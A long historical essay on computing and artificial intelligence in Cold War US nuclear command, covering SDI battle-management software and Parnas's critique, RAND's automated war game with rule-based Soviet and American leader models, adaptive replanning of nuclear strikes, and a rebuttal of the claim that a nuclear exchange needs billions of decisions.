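Mistakenly firing a defensive weapon would usually do much less harm than mistakenly firing a nuclear missile. The Eastport Study Group considered orbiting rockets and bullets that would destroy a target by hitting it, and lasers or other beams that might follow later. It said none of these weapons could cause damage on the ground. If test data had set off such a defence, the United States might have wasted expensive interceptors on missiles that did not exist, whereas an ICBM launch set off by the same data could have killed millions of people.

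The panel similarly wrote that people had to control offensive nuclear forces, but that a purely defensive force might not need the same degree of control. It also denied that using SDI's sensors for warning implied an automatic response. High-altitude sensors might detect an attack earlier than existing systems, which would give people more time to decide.

But the Soviet Union could have read a defensive reaction as an attack. If an American defence had destroyed the four submarine missiles in the Soviet exercise of March 1980, Soviet leaders would have seen the United States open fire on their forces in peacetime. A weapon that could hit a rising rocket could probably also hit a satellite, so Soviet officers who suddenly lost their warning satellites would have had to ask whether the Americans were blinding them before a first strike. From a distance, a rising ground-based interceptor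 could also have looked like the start of a missile attack.

A missile defence works better against a small, disorganised retaliation than against a full attack, so it is most useful to a country that has already struck first. If an American president switched it on as a precaution during a crisis, Soviet leaders might take this as a sign that American missiles were about to launch.

Automatic firing could also have misled the American side. The panel expected some sensors to serve both the defence and the offensive forces, and it wanted the defence's computers to exchange information with the other command systems. If the defence had opened fire automatically, the officers advising the president would have learned of it and might have given the warning more weight, even though the shots would have been based on the same data as the warning and added no new evidence of an attack.

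Rycroft (1985) argued in *Star Wars*, an article in Peace Magazine, that faster weapons and computer decisions would make accidental nuclear war more likely. This argument leaves out a step for a defence that controlled only its own weapons, because a mistaken shot would lead to nuclear war only if a leader on one side then decided to launch. In calm times, a leader might demand an explanation instead. A launch would be much easier to imagine in a severe crisis, which is also when an automatic defence would most likely have been switched on.

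### The Fletcher study and the size of the software

After Reagan's speech, James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led a government study of whether missile defence was technically feasible. A summary published by the Reagan Library (2025) lists battle management, communications and data processing as one of the study's six subjects. The others were sensors, two kinds of weapons, overall design and enemy countermeasures. Each subject had its own classified report.

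The battle management volume described an ideal system in which every sensor and weapon had all the information it might need. A shared record would hold the track of every object in the battle. The description made it possible to estimate how much computing and communication a defence would require, but Fletcher's team warned that it was not a design manual. They also wanted to know how well weapons could choose targets with only local information. Their main advice was to design the software together with the rest of the defence instead of adding it at the end.

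Contractors produced ten design studies in early 1985. The Eastport Study Group found that the contractors whose designs it reviewed had followed Fletcher's ideal far too closely and ignored his advice about software. They had planned the sensors and weapons first and left battle management to be added later for less than 5 per cent of the total cost. The panel judged that the designs had enough sensors and weapons but were infeasible because the software would be too complicated to write and test.

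It was uncertain how much software the defence would need. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative's Battle Management/Command* (Gozzo, 1985), an Air Force master's thesis, gives an estimate of nearly ten million lines of code. It also cites a trade association's forecast that SDI's command systems would be three to five times as complex as any then in operation. By 1986 the Space Command and NORAD already ran at least twenty million lines, but staff used those systems every day and could find and correct faults. The SDI software would have had to manage a full attack correctly the first time one occurred.

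Rycroft reported Fletcher's estimate that adequate testing would take 50 million debugging runs. If each run simulated a half-hour attack in real time, a single computer would need about 2,850 years. Many fast computers working together could finish in a practical time if the simulation was simple enough. The Eastport panel expected simulations of broad strategy to run much faster than a real battle, while detailed simulations of sensors and weapons might run many times slower, so the tests that were easiest to repeat would include the least detail.

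When SDIO released the panel's report in February 1986, it accepted that battle management might be the hardest part of the programme, calling it potentially "the long pole in the tent". The Air Force officers responsible for buying command systems had a similar view. *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described battle management as critical to whether SDI was feasible.

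### Expectations of artificial intelligence

Some military researchers hoped that artificial intelligence would make the software manageable. Gozzo, an Air Force captain, reviewed the literature and interviewed people in the Defense Department. They expected the most help from expert systems and related programs that stored specialist knowledge, programs that understood ordinary language, and automatic programming, in which a computer writes code from a description of the task.

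The people Gozzo interviewed saw uses for artificial intelligence in almost every part of the problem. It might classify events, distinguish warheads from decoys, and decide where to point sensors and which weapons to use. It might also write some of the software and make testing easier. Gozzo concluded that its use in SDI was inevitable, but warned readers not to take the results as facts. Gozzo interviewed only people inside the department, partly because they were more likely to provide information, and their opinions were about technology that mostly did not exist.

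Cooper had also told an Air Force Association meeting that artificial intelligence could have a "revolutionary impact" on military operations in space. His example was a satellite that could work for months or years without human help. Looking after itself is a different task from deciding what to shoot, but such a satellite would still have been useful to SDI, because a defence with thousands of weapons in orbit could not have had a team of operators for each one.

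The Eastport Study Group was less hopeful. It advised SDIO not to look for a "magic bullet" and doubted that artificial intelligence, expert systems or automatic programming alone would be enough. Like the Defense Science Board's appendix on missile defence, it expected conventional programs to provide most of the automation.

### Parnas's case against trusting the software

The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the Eastport panel on 28 June 1985 and sent SDIO eight short essays on why he thought the software could not be trustworthy. They appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Parnas had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and wrote that he had never objected to defence research in general.

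He began with the difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds loads of 10 and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 15, because a small change in load has a small effect on the bridge. But a program that handles 10 missiles and 20 missiles correctly may fail at 15 because of a single mistaken instruction. A large program can be in too many different states for anyone to test them all, and unlike much computer hardware, it does not consist of many copies of one simple part.

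Parnas argued that programmers had learned through trial and error to live with software faults. They released a program once they were finding new faults slowly enough, then corrected the rest as people used it. The armed forces did the same. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to change software, and people wrote debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defence would have no such period of correction, because its first real use would be in a nuclear war that might be over before anyone found a fault.

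Programmers had to make assumptions about how Soviet warheads and decoys would look to the sensors, but the Soviet Union could change their appearance on the day of the attack. Soviet forces could also destroy some of the computers and jam the links between them. The program's designers would not know how many targets there would be or how much computing power would be left, and they could not be confident about the worst case. The program would still have to finish its calculations on time.

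Parnas had seen systems keep working after parts of them failed, but only when failures were rare, independent of each other and familiar from experience, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. He thought a missile defence would meet none of these conditions.

He then considered the technologies that might rescue the project. He called the expert-system approach dangerous because its builders added rules whenever they found a case the old rules did not cover, which made the program hard to predict. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. In his view, automatic programming was only a new name for better programming languages. The mathematical proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a program of ten million lines would be at least 20,000 times as long. Nobody could write a trustworthy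 specification for this one either.

Parnas concluded that nobody could be confident that the software would work, though he did not prove that it would fail. He therefore expected nuclear missiles to remain a powerful threat. Reagan had asked for a way to make them "impotent and obsolete", but a country could not give up its nuclear deterrent in return for a defence it did not trust.

Parnas also complained that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued. That was a reason to read its report carefully, but it did not show that the panel's technical arguments were wrong.

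Other computer scientists raised similar objections around the same time. Jacky had argued in The Atlantic that the computing would not work, and four prominent computer scientists debated the question at MIT later in 1985, as Jacky recalled in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (2023). Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* said that reliable software might be impossible. A petition circulated at Berkeley, *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, declared that a defence reliable enough to protect the population from a Soviet first strike was not technically feasible. The petition was evidence of opinion in the field but added little to Parnas's reasoning.

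### The Eastport panel's reply

The Eastport Study Group published its report in December 1985 and thanked Parnas in it. The panel agreed with him that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the full defence short of a war, and that software technology would improve slowly. But it concluded that suitable software was possible within several years if SDIO chose a simpler design for the whole defence.

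The panel wanted the parts of the defence to depend less on each other. The magazine IEEE Spectrum had written in September that a missile defence would have to act "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions timed in milliseconds. The panel disagreed and compared the defence to an army, in which the commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. A battle group might update its picture of nearby missiles every hundredth of a second, but it would send only a short summary to the higher levels, which might need one about once a second.

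This was possible because a weapon did not need data on missiles it could not reach, or a perfect record of the battle. A bank's computers must record every payment to keep its accounts correct, but a satellite that lost its list of targets could build a new one from what its sensors detected next.

The main drawback of letting weapons choose their targets independently was wasted shots. If 100 weapons each picked one of 100 missiles at random, about 37 missiles would not be fired at because some weapons would pick the same target. In the panel's preliminary simulations, weapons that chose independently, using only their own sensors, needed about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence to destroy the same number of missiles. They must therefore have done better than choosing at random in a single volley, perhaps by favouring nearby targets or by seeing which missiles had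 survived earlier shots.

The panel called this a slight loss, but if a coordinated defence needed 40,000 shots in orbit, an independent one would need 48,000. The panel still thought the extra hardware was worth buying, because a cheaper defence would be useless if its software failed.

The panel proposed to solve the testing problem by testing the battle groups separately. The United States had never tested a full nuclear strike either, but it had confidence in its missiles because one missile's failure did not normally cause another's. If a type of missile had hit its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners could expect about 80 per cent of those missiles to hit their targets in a war. The panel wanted to apply the same reasoning to battle groups.

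This works only if the groups fail independently. Suppose that each of ten groups has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten million. If all ten share a hidden fault that has a 20 per cent chance of appearing in a real attack, the chance is 20 per cent. The panel proposed that different companies write different programs for the groups. But it admitted that separate teams might make the same mistakes, and recommended research into how often they did.

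Soviet decoys were a harder problem for this plan. Even if separate companies had written perfect programs, a new type of decoy could have deceived every group at once, because all the programs would have relied on the same mistaken idea of what a warhead looked like. American ICBMs face less of this difficulty because they fly to fixed targets and do not have to identify anything on the way. The comparison with testing missiles is therefore weakest in midcourse. The panel also conceded that one useful form of coordination in that phase, preventing too many warheads from reaching the same area, would be hard to test directly and would depend on simulation.

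Parnas and the panel also had different standards for success. The panel thought the first defences could help by stopping enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, though it did not expect them to be nearly perfect. A later system might make the United States less dependent on retaliation, but the panel did not promise perfect protection.

If 10,000 warheads had to pass through three layers of a very good defence, and each layer stopped 80 per cent of those that reached it, 80 would still get through. Such a defence might spoil a Soviet plan to destroy American missile silos, especially if Soviet planners could not predict which warheads would get through, but it would not protect American cities.

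Parnas was right about Reagan's original goal. The panel gave good reasons to think useful software for a limited defence was possible, and it showed that part of the difficulty came from designs that required too much coordination. But it did not show that anyone could predict how well the defence would work against an unfamiliar Soviet attack.

### Later studies and the end of SDI

The dispute continued for the rest of the decade. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, published *SDI*, a study of the technology, its ability to survive an attack and its software. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, the study found a significant probability that the software would cause a catastrophic failure. The foundation, a conservative think tank that had supported missile defence since the early 1980s, rejected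 this finding and denied that the Soviet Union could easily jam the defence's communications. The office's finding was closer to Parnas's position than to the panel's, although a significant chance of failure might have been acceptable in a defence meant only to make an attack less certain to succeed.

SDI's designs also moved towards greater independence for other reasons. In 1990 SDIO chose Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small orbiting interceptors that each carried sensors and a computer. Its supporters expected it to be cheaper and harder to destroy than a few large satellites. It also resembled the Eastport panel's recommendation, because each interceptor could do much of the work itself. The Soviet Union collapsed the following year, and SDIO turned to defence against attacks of up to 200 warheads, in which the computers would have had far fewer objects to track.

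The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993 and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. The United States never deployed the orbiting weapons, so nobody had to decide whether a computer could fire them without the president's approval.

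## RAND's automated war game and the replanning of nuclear strikes

While SDI's designers worried about having only minutes to act, the Pentagon also paid for artificial intelligence for nuclear war work that allowed more time. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works largely for the armed forces, built a war game in which programs played the American and Soviet leaders. DARPA's Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment dealt with rewriting the nuclear war plan after an attack. Neither project was meant to let a computer respond to an attack by itself.

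### The RAND Strategy Assessment Center

In 1979 the Defense Department concluded that American analysis of nuclear war was often shallow, and asked for new methods. Many studies examined a single massive exchange of missiles without considering how the war had started or what the survivors might do next. War games with human teams gave a fuller picture, but they were slow, usually covered one scenario and could not be repeated exactly. RAND proposed replacing some or all of the human players with computer programs.

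Work on the automated war game began in April 1980, according to *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983). The money came from the Defense Nuclear Agency and from the Director of Net Assessment, whose office compares American and foreign military strength for the secretary of defense. RAND also automated for speed, but its aim was to make research faster. A program that could play a whole war quickly would let analysts change one assumption at a time and run the war again.

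The game had four main programs, which RAND called agents:

- Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union.
- Blue Agent made decisions for the United States.
- Scenario Agent, later renamed Green Agent, decided what other countries did, such as whether they joined the war or let a superpower use their bases.
- Force Agent kept track of military forces around the world and calculated the results of battles.

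People could take over any of these roles. Often, a human team played the United States against an automated Red Agent, partly because few specialists were available to play Soviet leaders.

Nobody knew how either government would behave in a nuclear war, so RAND wrote several models of each one's leaders, calling the Soviet models "Ivans" and the American ones "Sams". *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes two in detail. Ivan K represented an opportunist who wanted to avoid nuclear war but was willing to fight one he thought inevitable. Sam 5 represented a leader who would use a few nuclear weapons to show resolve, and would regard his strategy as a failure if general nuclear fighting followed.

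To create a new Ivan, an analyst first wrote a short essay on the leader's outlook, then filled in a checklist of traits such as willingness to take risks. The analyst next sketched the choices this leader would expect to face and wrote down his guiding principles, and only then wrote the rules. Each prototype leader had about 4,000 lines of code in Rand-Abel, a programming language that RAND had designed to read somewhat like English.

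### How an Ivan decided whether to escalate

RAND arranged its imagined wars on a ladder of 17 situations. The lowest was Soviet preparation to invade Iran, and the highest was nuclear war between the American and Soviet homelands. One published set of rules covers a war in Europe in which there has been a small, demonstrative use of nuclear weapons. Suppose that NATO fired them, Soviet troops are still advancing, and the Soviet Union has 1.6 times as many usable nuclear weapons in Europe as NATO. The program would then work through these steps:

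1. A simulated military command reports that NATO has used nuclear weapons. This breaks one of the conditions of the current war plan, so the leader program starts to run.
2. The program gives the ground war and the balance of nuclear forces a rating each, and takes the worse of the two as the state of the main war. Here both ratings are "progress".
3. It rates the fighting elsewhere as "marginal", the prospects of the present course as "good" and the risks as "marginal".
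4. It looks up this combination in a table. The first choice is to keep nuclear use at the demonstrative level, which could include answering NATO in kind. The second is general use of battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe.
5. It selects a war plan for each region and sets the commanders' permissions. By default, the Soviet commander on the central front in Europe may now use nuclear weapons within the limits of the plan, but the commanders on the northern and southern flanks may not.
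6. It tests the plan by playing the war forward in a smaller game inside the main one. If the plan fails, the program can try other strategies, then other objectives, and finally the more violent second choice. If every plan fails, it alerts the human operator.

Step 2 uses a rule that RAND wrote for the next stage of the war, when battlefield nuclear weapons are in general use. Applying it at this stage is a simplification, but the example still shows how much could depend on one number.

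| Ground war | Soviet nuclear forces in Europe relative to NATO's | State of the main war | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| progress | 1.6 | progress | stay at demonstrative use | general battlefield use |
| goals met | 1.9 | progress | stay at demonstrative use | general battlefield use |
| goals met | 2.0 | goals met | end the war | none listed |

In the last two rows the Soviet army has achieved all its goals. At a ratio of 2.0 this Ivan ends the war, but at 1.9 it fights on and may escalate. No Soviet leader would have treated two such close ratios so differently. RAND accepted rules this crude because an analyst could find the threshold, change it and see whether the war still ended the same way.

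The test in step 6 also depended on which description of the American president Ivan used. RAND supplied six, ranging from a president who might surrender to avoid a large war to one who might strike first with nuclear weapons. A plan that passed against the first president could fail against the second. The program could change descriptions during the war. If it started with a timid president, it would switch to a tougher one after warning signs that NATO was preparing to use nuclear weapons.

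This let the agents make mistakes, which was one of the system's best features. Red could choose a plan that made sense against the opponent it had assumed but was disastrous against the actual Blue Agent. Analysts could then follow a war in which each side misread the other and check which wrong belief had caused the damage.

### Uses and limits of the war game

RAND's experiments in 1982 simulated a war that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended in an intercontinental nuclear exchange. Davis and Winnefeld hoped the Defense Department would set up its own centre to test war plans, planned forces and theories of escalation in the same way. The completed software became known as the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS).

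RAND developed the leader models more slowly than the rest. By April 1986 it had shown them in briefings and demonstrations and had held several seminar games on the decisions they were supposed to make, but had not yet used them in a study for a client. Davis and colleagues wanted people to work with the models and overrule their foolish decisions. They judged a model by whether it usually did as well as an experienced human team and whether it helped analysts find the source of a disagreement.

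Those tests are reasonable for a research tool, but they cannot show that a model predicts what leaders would do, because the superpowers had never fought each other and there was nothing to check the rules against. RAND hesitated to call the models expert systems for the same reason. One reviewer of the 1986 report thought Ivan K was a "mealy-mouthed" compromise unlike any real Soviet leader, while others found it very realistic.

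The models also left out much of what makes a real decision hard, including personal political pressures on leaders. RAND's list of needed improvements included the pace of events, its effect on whether leaders behaved rationally, and damage to the command system. The 1986 models are therefore poor evidence on whether humans decide too slowly, because they showed little about how a president would behave with ten minutes to decide and half the communications gone.

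Andrew Keith, who studied RSAS in a 2025 thesis at the Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, blames its failure as a decision tool on its rules. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* summarises his finding that the rules became too opaque for government users and military staff to interpret or control, and that both groups eventually abandoned the models.

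This result is awkward for RAND, which had made transparency one of its main requirements and expected analysts with little programming experience to read and change the rules. Both accounts can be right. A single line that treats NATO mobilisation as warning of war is easy to read, but it is much harder to see how that line will affect a decision thousands of lines later, after the program has combined it with ratings of the fighting and a guess about the enemy. The people who wrote the rules could trace these effects more easily than a staff officer who had just received the software.

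RAND has since built ROMANCER, a smaller escalation model inspired by the older system. It concentrates on how leaders think and feel about each other and contains much less detail about military operations. RAND says it is not designed to predict what particular leaders would do. Work on the older system began in 1980, although RAND dates the system to the 1970s, when it was first discussed.

### How planners built the SIOP

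RSAS let analysts study a nuclear war as it changed from day to day. The actual war plan was much less flexible. Before 1960 the Air Force and the Navy planned their nuclear strikes separately, and the Navy's new Polaris missile submarines made this a bigger problem. Some in the Air Force wanted Strategic Air Command to control the submarines. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir of his career in military analysis, Glenn Kent recalls advising an Air Force general to drop that idea, because the other services would fight it, and to ask for a single plan instead.

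Kent proposed a joint planning group in Omaha, next to Strategic Air Command's headquarters, with the command's general in charge and an admiral as his deputy. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, created in 1960, followed this pattern and produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP).

The staff first selected targets from intelligence reports and decided which kind of weapon suited each. It then grouped the targets into packages. A bomber could attack several targets on one flight if they lay along a route it had the fuel to fly. A missile with several warheads could hit several targets only if they were close enough together for its warheads to reach them all. The staff also had to time the strikes so that one American explosion did not destroy another American warhead or bomber approaching its target.

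All these choices depended on each other. Moving one target to a different missile could leave a gap in the first missile's package and overload the second, and changing a bomber's route could put it near another weapon's explosion. Preparing a new version of the whole plan took many months. The results went into the missiles, the bomber crews' folders and the book of options that accompanied the president, so that an order could be short enough to send in seconds.

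Planning strikes in peacetime let the president respond quickly but gave him less flexibility. It suited a first response, because the forces at the start of a war would be close to those the planners had counted. The prepared plan was much less useful for the strikes that might come later, which American planners called "follow-on" operations.

### What an attack would do to a fixed plan

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose that ten missiles with three warheads each cover 30 targets, and that an enemy attack destroys four of the missiles. The other six carry 18 warheads. If ten of the 30 targets were silos that the enemy has since emptied, the old plan will, on average, waste six of those warheads on empty silos and hit 12 of the 20 targets that still matter. A new plan could hit as many as 18 with the same missiles.

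A computer is better suited than a person to finding the new plan, because there are more than 86 million ways to choose 18 targets from 30, even before accounting for which three can share a missile. Most of these combinations would be impossible or plainly bad, and good software could discard them quickly without a person judging each one. Someone still has to decide which targets matter most and which must not be hit.

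Losses would not be random in a real war, and some targets would move. Soviet mobile missiles were a growing problem in the 1980s because they could leave their bases in a crisis, and planners working months earlier could not know where they would be. A fixed plan could also be politically useless. If leaders wanted to stop the fighting after a limited exchange, they might need an attack that spared the enemy's capital, or the commanders who could order a ceasefire, and the planners might not have prepared one that fitted the circumstances.

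The fixed plan would still have had some use after the first strikes, because surviving submarines could fire at cities and factories, which do not move. It would have been useless mainly for a war that leaders still hoped to control.

Loading a new target into a missile was also only the last step. Before that, somebody had to find the target and get the information to the command post, the president or a successor had to decide that an attack was needed, planners had to assign the weapons, and the orders had to reach the crews. Faster planning software could cut the time needed to assign weapons from months to minutes, but it would not help if a radio link was broken.

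### The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment

DARPA took up the problem in the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment of the late 1980s and early 1990s. "Survivable" meant that planning had to continue after an attack on the command system, even if the large computers in Omaha were destroyed. "Adaptive" meant that planners should be able to change the strikes to match the remaining weapons and the latest information on targets.

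The aim was to cut planning time from months or days to hours or minutes. This was a more realistic use of artificial intelligence than the Navy's battle management project, which needed software to infer an enemy's intentions. Matching weapons to targets follows definite rules about range, fuel and timing, and engineers could learn those rules from planners who had done the work for decades. RAND had no such experienced people to learn from when it wrote rules for Soviet leaders.

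They still had no experience of doing the work during a nuclear war. A peacetime experiment could show that software quickly produced a valid plan from the data it received, but not whether the data would arrive in a war. After an attack, reports on surviving missiles might be hours old, and reconnaissance satellites might no longer be working. A program would calculate just as quickly from false reports, and the resulting plan could look just as complete.

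### Adaptive planning at Strategic Command

US Strategic Command replaced Strategic Air Command in 1992 and took over nuclear planning. Its Strategic War Planning System created and checked the SIOP and produced the accompanying documents. The system had to support both deliberate planning, the slow preparation of the full plan in peacetime, and adaptive planning, which meant changing strikes or preparing new ones as events required. It also had to work at fixed and mobile sites, so the idea of planning away from headquarters continued after the Cold War.

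A set of Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM) requirements for the system lists deliberate and adaptive planning under separate headings. By then adaptive planning was part of the command's ordinary business and no longer just an experiment. This does not prove that the DARPA work led directly to the later software, because Strategic Command had its own reasons for wanting flexibility. As nuclear, chemical and biological weapons spread, it might have to plan against countries that the SIOP had hardly considered.

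Public information about automated targeting aids in 2025 and 2026 is much more general. There are accounts of the software that lays out options at the command centres, and General Cotton promised faster decision support in 2025, but neither the accounts nor his promise describes a targeting program. Nuclear targeting software is highly classified, so the lack of public detail is weak evidence about how much artificial intelligence it contains.

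The Air Force has been more open about smaller uses of artificial intelligence. On the Air University page, staff from the command that runs the bombers and ICBMs and from one of its missile wings ask whether it could find recurring problems in records of nuclear exercises. They also complain that many exercises stop when nuclear fighting begins, or that the organisers step in to prevent escalation. Officers therefore get little practice at the stage of a war for which adaptive planning exists.

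### Replanning and the argument from speed

The complaint that people are too slow is made about both launch on warning and replanning, but the work and the deadline differ. In launch on warning, a president has to choose among existing plans before the enemy's warheads arrive. The deadline for a follow-on strike depends on how long the surviving forces and communications will last and how soon the targets will move, and it could be hours or days away.

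Staff work is also the slow part. A president might take five minutes to decide to attack a group of mobile missiles, but that decision would be useless if planners needed two days to prepare the attack. Automating the preparation does not require automating the decision, and it can even give the president more time to decide. If a strike has to begin within 12 hours, cutting planning from ten hours to half an hour leaves the president eleven and a half hours instead of two to consider the strike, collect damage reports, consult allies or try to end the war.

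Leaders might not use the time that way. Commanders who know that a new plan takes half an hour may press for an earlier strike, especially if they fear that the enemy can replan just as quickly. Software could also narrow the options the president chooses from. If planners have set the program to rank military targets above everything else, it may never produce an option that spares the enemy's leaders so that they can negotiate, and a tired president may not think to ask for one.

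Faster replanning makes it less urgent to launch on warning, because it makes the forces that survive an attack more useful. This is a strong argument for it, provided the command system also survives. Critics of limited nuclear war could answer that a government that always has an up-to-date plan may think it can control such a war, and so be more willing to start one. RSAS was built partly to study such questions, but its results depended on which versions of Sam and Ivan the analyst chose.

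## The claim that a nuclear exchange needs billions of decisions in half an hour

The most extreme version of the decision-speed argument is that a nuclear exchange would require billions of decisions in half an hour, so computers would have to make most of them. This claim has no known first-hand source, and unless one is found, nobody can fairly attribute it to DARPA or to any particular official. The most likely places to find one are the congressional hearings of the mid-1980s on military computing and missile defence, and interviews with managers of the time such as Robert Cooper.

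### Similar statements

Several documents from the 1980s make similar claims, but they describe the pace of events or the amount of information, not the number of decisions. The nearest official statement is in DARPA's 1983 plan. DARPA expected missile defence to rely almost completely on automation but did not estimate the number of decisions. Campbell wrote that only computers could handle the volume of information in a modern nuclear force within the "narrow window of time" available. He thought people working by hand would need years to sort and assess it. Henry Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, reported the claim that only computers could judge quickly enough whether the other side had launched its missiles. He gave no number and thought the claim was wrong.

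The numbers that do appear refer to other things. The Christian Science Monitor's *STAR WARS. Will it work?*, from November 1985, said that a missile defence centre would have to watch thousands of objects, including rockets, warheads, strips of foil and decoy balloons. IEEE Spectrum gave a figure of perhaps millions of coordinated actions the same year. In an article on General Electric's battlefield software, the Los Angeles Times (1985) described a computer that could retain "millions of bits" of information. The word "billions" appears in a piece of fiction from NDU Press (2018), in which artificial intelligence combines "billions of diverse data points" before a war in the South China Sea.

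Someone may have turned a count of data or computer operations into a count of decisions. This is only a guess, but the arithmetic shows how easily it could happen.

### The arithmetic

Half an hour is 1,800 seconds, so one billion decisions would mean about 556,000 every second. If each person made one decision a second without a break, this would take about 556,000 people. Two billion decisions, the minimum for "billions", would take twice as many.

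Computers passed this rate long ago, if each instruction they carry out counts as a decision. In *Ballistic Missile Defense*, Davis and Couch estimated that a computer tracking objects as they fell towards their targets needed about 3,000 instructions to update one object's position and speed after each radar pulse. Updating 300 objects 20 times a second would therefore take 18 million instructions a second. Davis worked for the Army's missile defence technology centre, and Couch had helped write software for Safeguard, the Army's missile defence in North Dakota.

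At that rate, a computer would carry out 32.4 billion instructions in half an hour. The engagement that Davis and Couch described would last only about 30 seconds, enough time for 540 million. Safeguard's computer, designed in the 1960s, had to handle a peak of about 10 million instructions a second and could have carried out a billion in 100 seconds.

A larger defence could reach billions of decisions even under a stricter meaning of "decision", such as a yes-or-no test. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it tracks 100,000 objects, updates each one once a second for the full 1,800 seconds and applies ten tests at each update. Suppose also that one object in ten is a warhead and the defence fires once at each warhead.

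| What is counted | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no tests | 180 million updates × 10 | 1.8 billion |
| Track updates | 100,000 objects × 1,800 seconds | 180 million |
| Objects identified as a warhead or a decoy | one result for each object | 100,000 |
| Weapons assigned to warheads | 100,000 ÷ 10 | 10,000 |
| Permission to open fire | one for the whole defence, or one for each part | 1 to a few |

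The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If the defence updated each track 20 times a second, as in Davis and Couch's example, the number of tests would rise to 36 billion. If it tracked only 10,000 objects once a second, the number would fall to 180 million. Neither change would alter the number of choices the president had about the war.

"Billions" can therefore be a reasonable estimate of the operations in a missile defence, but it is wrong for the choices leaders would have to make about fighting a nuclear war.

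### Computations and decisions

A computation applies a rule to data, while a decision, in the sense that matters for nuclear command, is a choice between courses of action by someone who has to weigh their consequences. Computers in a missile defence system do an enormous number of computations to carry out a few decisions.

Davis and Couch describe the computations in a radar defence. When the radar detects something, it sends another pulse to check that the echo is real. The computer opens a file on the object and directs several more pulses at it to establish its position and speed. It then tracks the object closely for a short time and tests whether it is a warhead. If it is not, the computer keeps tracking it at a lower rate to avoid repeating the whole process when the radar detects the object again.

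In the illustrative defence, 1.8 billion tests come from only ten rules, which engineers and officers would have had months to debate and choose in peacetime. One rule might set how much an object has to slow down in the atmosphere before the computer treats it as a decoy. Setting that threshold too high would waste interceptors on decoys, and setting it too low would let warheads through. People would choose the threshold once, and the computer would apply it 180 million times, repeating any mistake they had made.

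Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website on Russia's arsenal, points out that people already make nuclear decisions using information that computers have processed, so keeping a human in the loop does not resolve every concern. The rules behind these computations deserve careful examination because they can shape a decision, but each application of a rule is not a separate decision about war.

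Counting possible plans can also give a misleadingly large number. A planner who decides whether to attack each of 30 targets makes 30 choices, but there are about 1.07 billion (2^30) ways to make them. A computer may need to compare many of these combinations, while the president has to choose only one plan.

### What a president would have to decide

Some important choices would probably come before any missile was in the air. Chatham House (2022), in a report on nuclear decision-making, gives the examples of moving nuclear forces to high alert and sending nuclear weapons to a battlefield. After a warning of attack, the main choices would be these:

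| Choice | What sets the deadline | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to act on the warning | the fastest response the president wants to keep available | trust in the sensors and whether an attack makes political sense |
| Whether to launch the ICBMs before they are hit | missile flight time and the policy of launching on warning | the value of the missiles against the risk of a mistake |
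| Which war plan to order | the same for ICBMs, but much later for submarines | the purpose of the war and how many people it would kill |
| Whether to leave for a safer place | missile flight time | whether the president can still command on the way |
| Whether to contact the other government | how soon either side might fire again | whether its leaders want to stop or have made a mistake |
| Whether to let a missile defence fire | missile flight time | the harm a mistaken shot could do |
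| Whether to continue after the first strikes | how long forces and communications survive | what further attacks could achieve |

There are seven choices here, though one could divide them more finely. PC Gamer, drawing on a Wired article, says that a launch results from "a hundred little decisions, all of them made by humans". That informal estimate covers the officers in the chain of command as well as the president. Even a hundred decisions in half an hour would average one every 18 seconds, divided among many people.

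Most of these choices are hard because of what is at stake, and more calculations would not settle them. A computer that can estimate how many people a strike would kill still cannot establish how many deaths would be justified, or determine from radar data whether the other side's leaders fired by accident. A president with ten minutes to decide could be badly short of time even with only one such choice to make.

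Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated to Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched missiles. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* reports that the system showed five ICBMs, perhaps 20 minutes from their targets, after its sensors had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov had to make one judgement, using his knowledge of how nuclear wars were likely to start. He reasoned that a real American attack would not begin with so few missiles.

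### The argument, premise by premise

The flight times in the first premise of the decision-speed argument are accurate. But a missile's flight time limits how long a decision can take only if the decision has to take effect before the missile lands.

The argument's next premise is that the country must make certain decisions in that time or lose its weapons, its leaders or its chance to stop the attack. This is true of intercepting a missile, which must happen before it hits, and of getting the president out of Washington. For retaliation, the deadline depends on how the country has chosen to base and use its forces. It applies to ICBMs in silos but not to submarines at sea.

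The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* argues that keeping the option to launch quickly on warning leaves so little time to sort out confusing signals. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, former secretary of defense William Perry wrote in his memoir that short decision times were arguably necessary in the Cold War but no longer were. He wanted to take nuclear weapons off prompt-launch status everywhere. The Japan Times reported in 2017 that some nuclear strategists would go further and scrap the ICBMs, which would remove the deadline for launching them.

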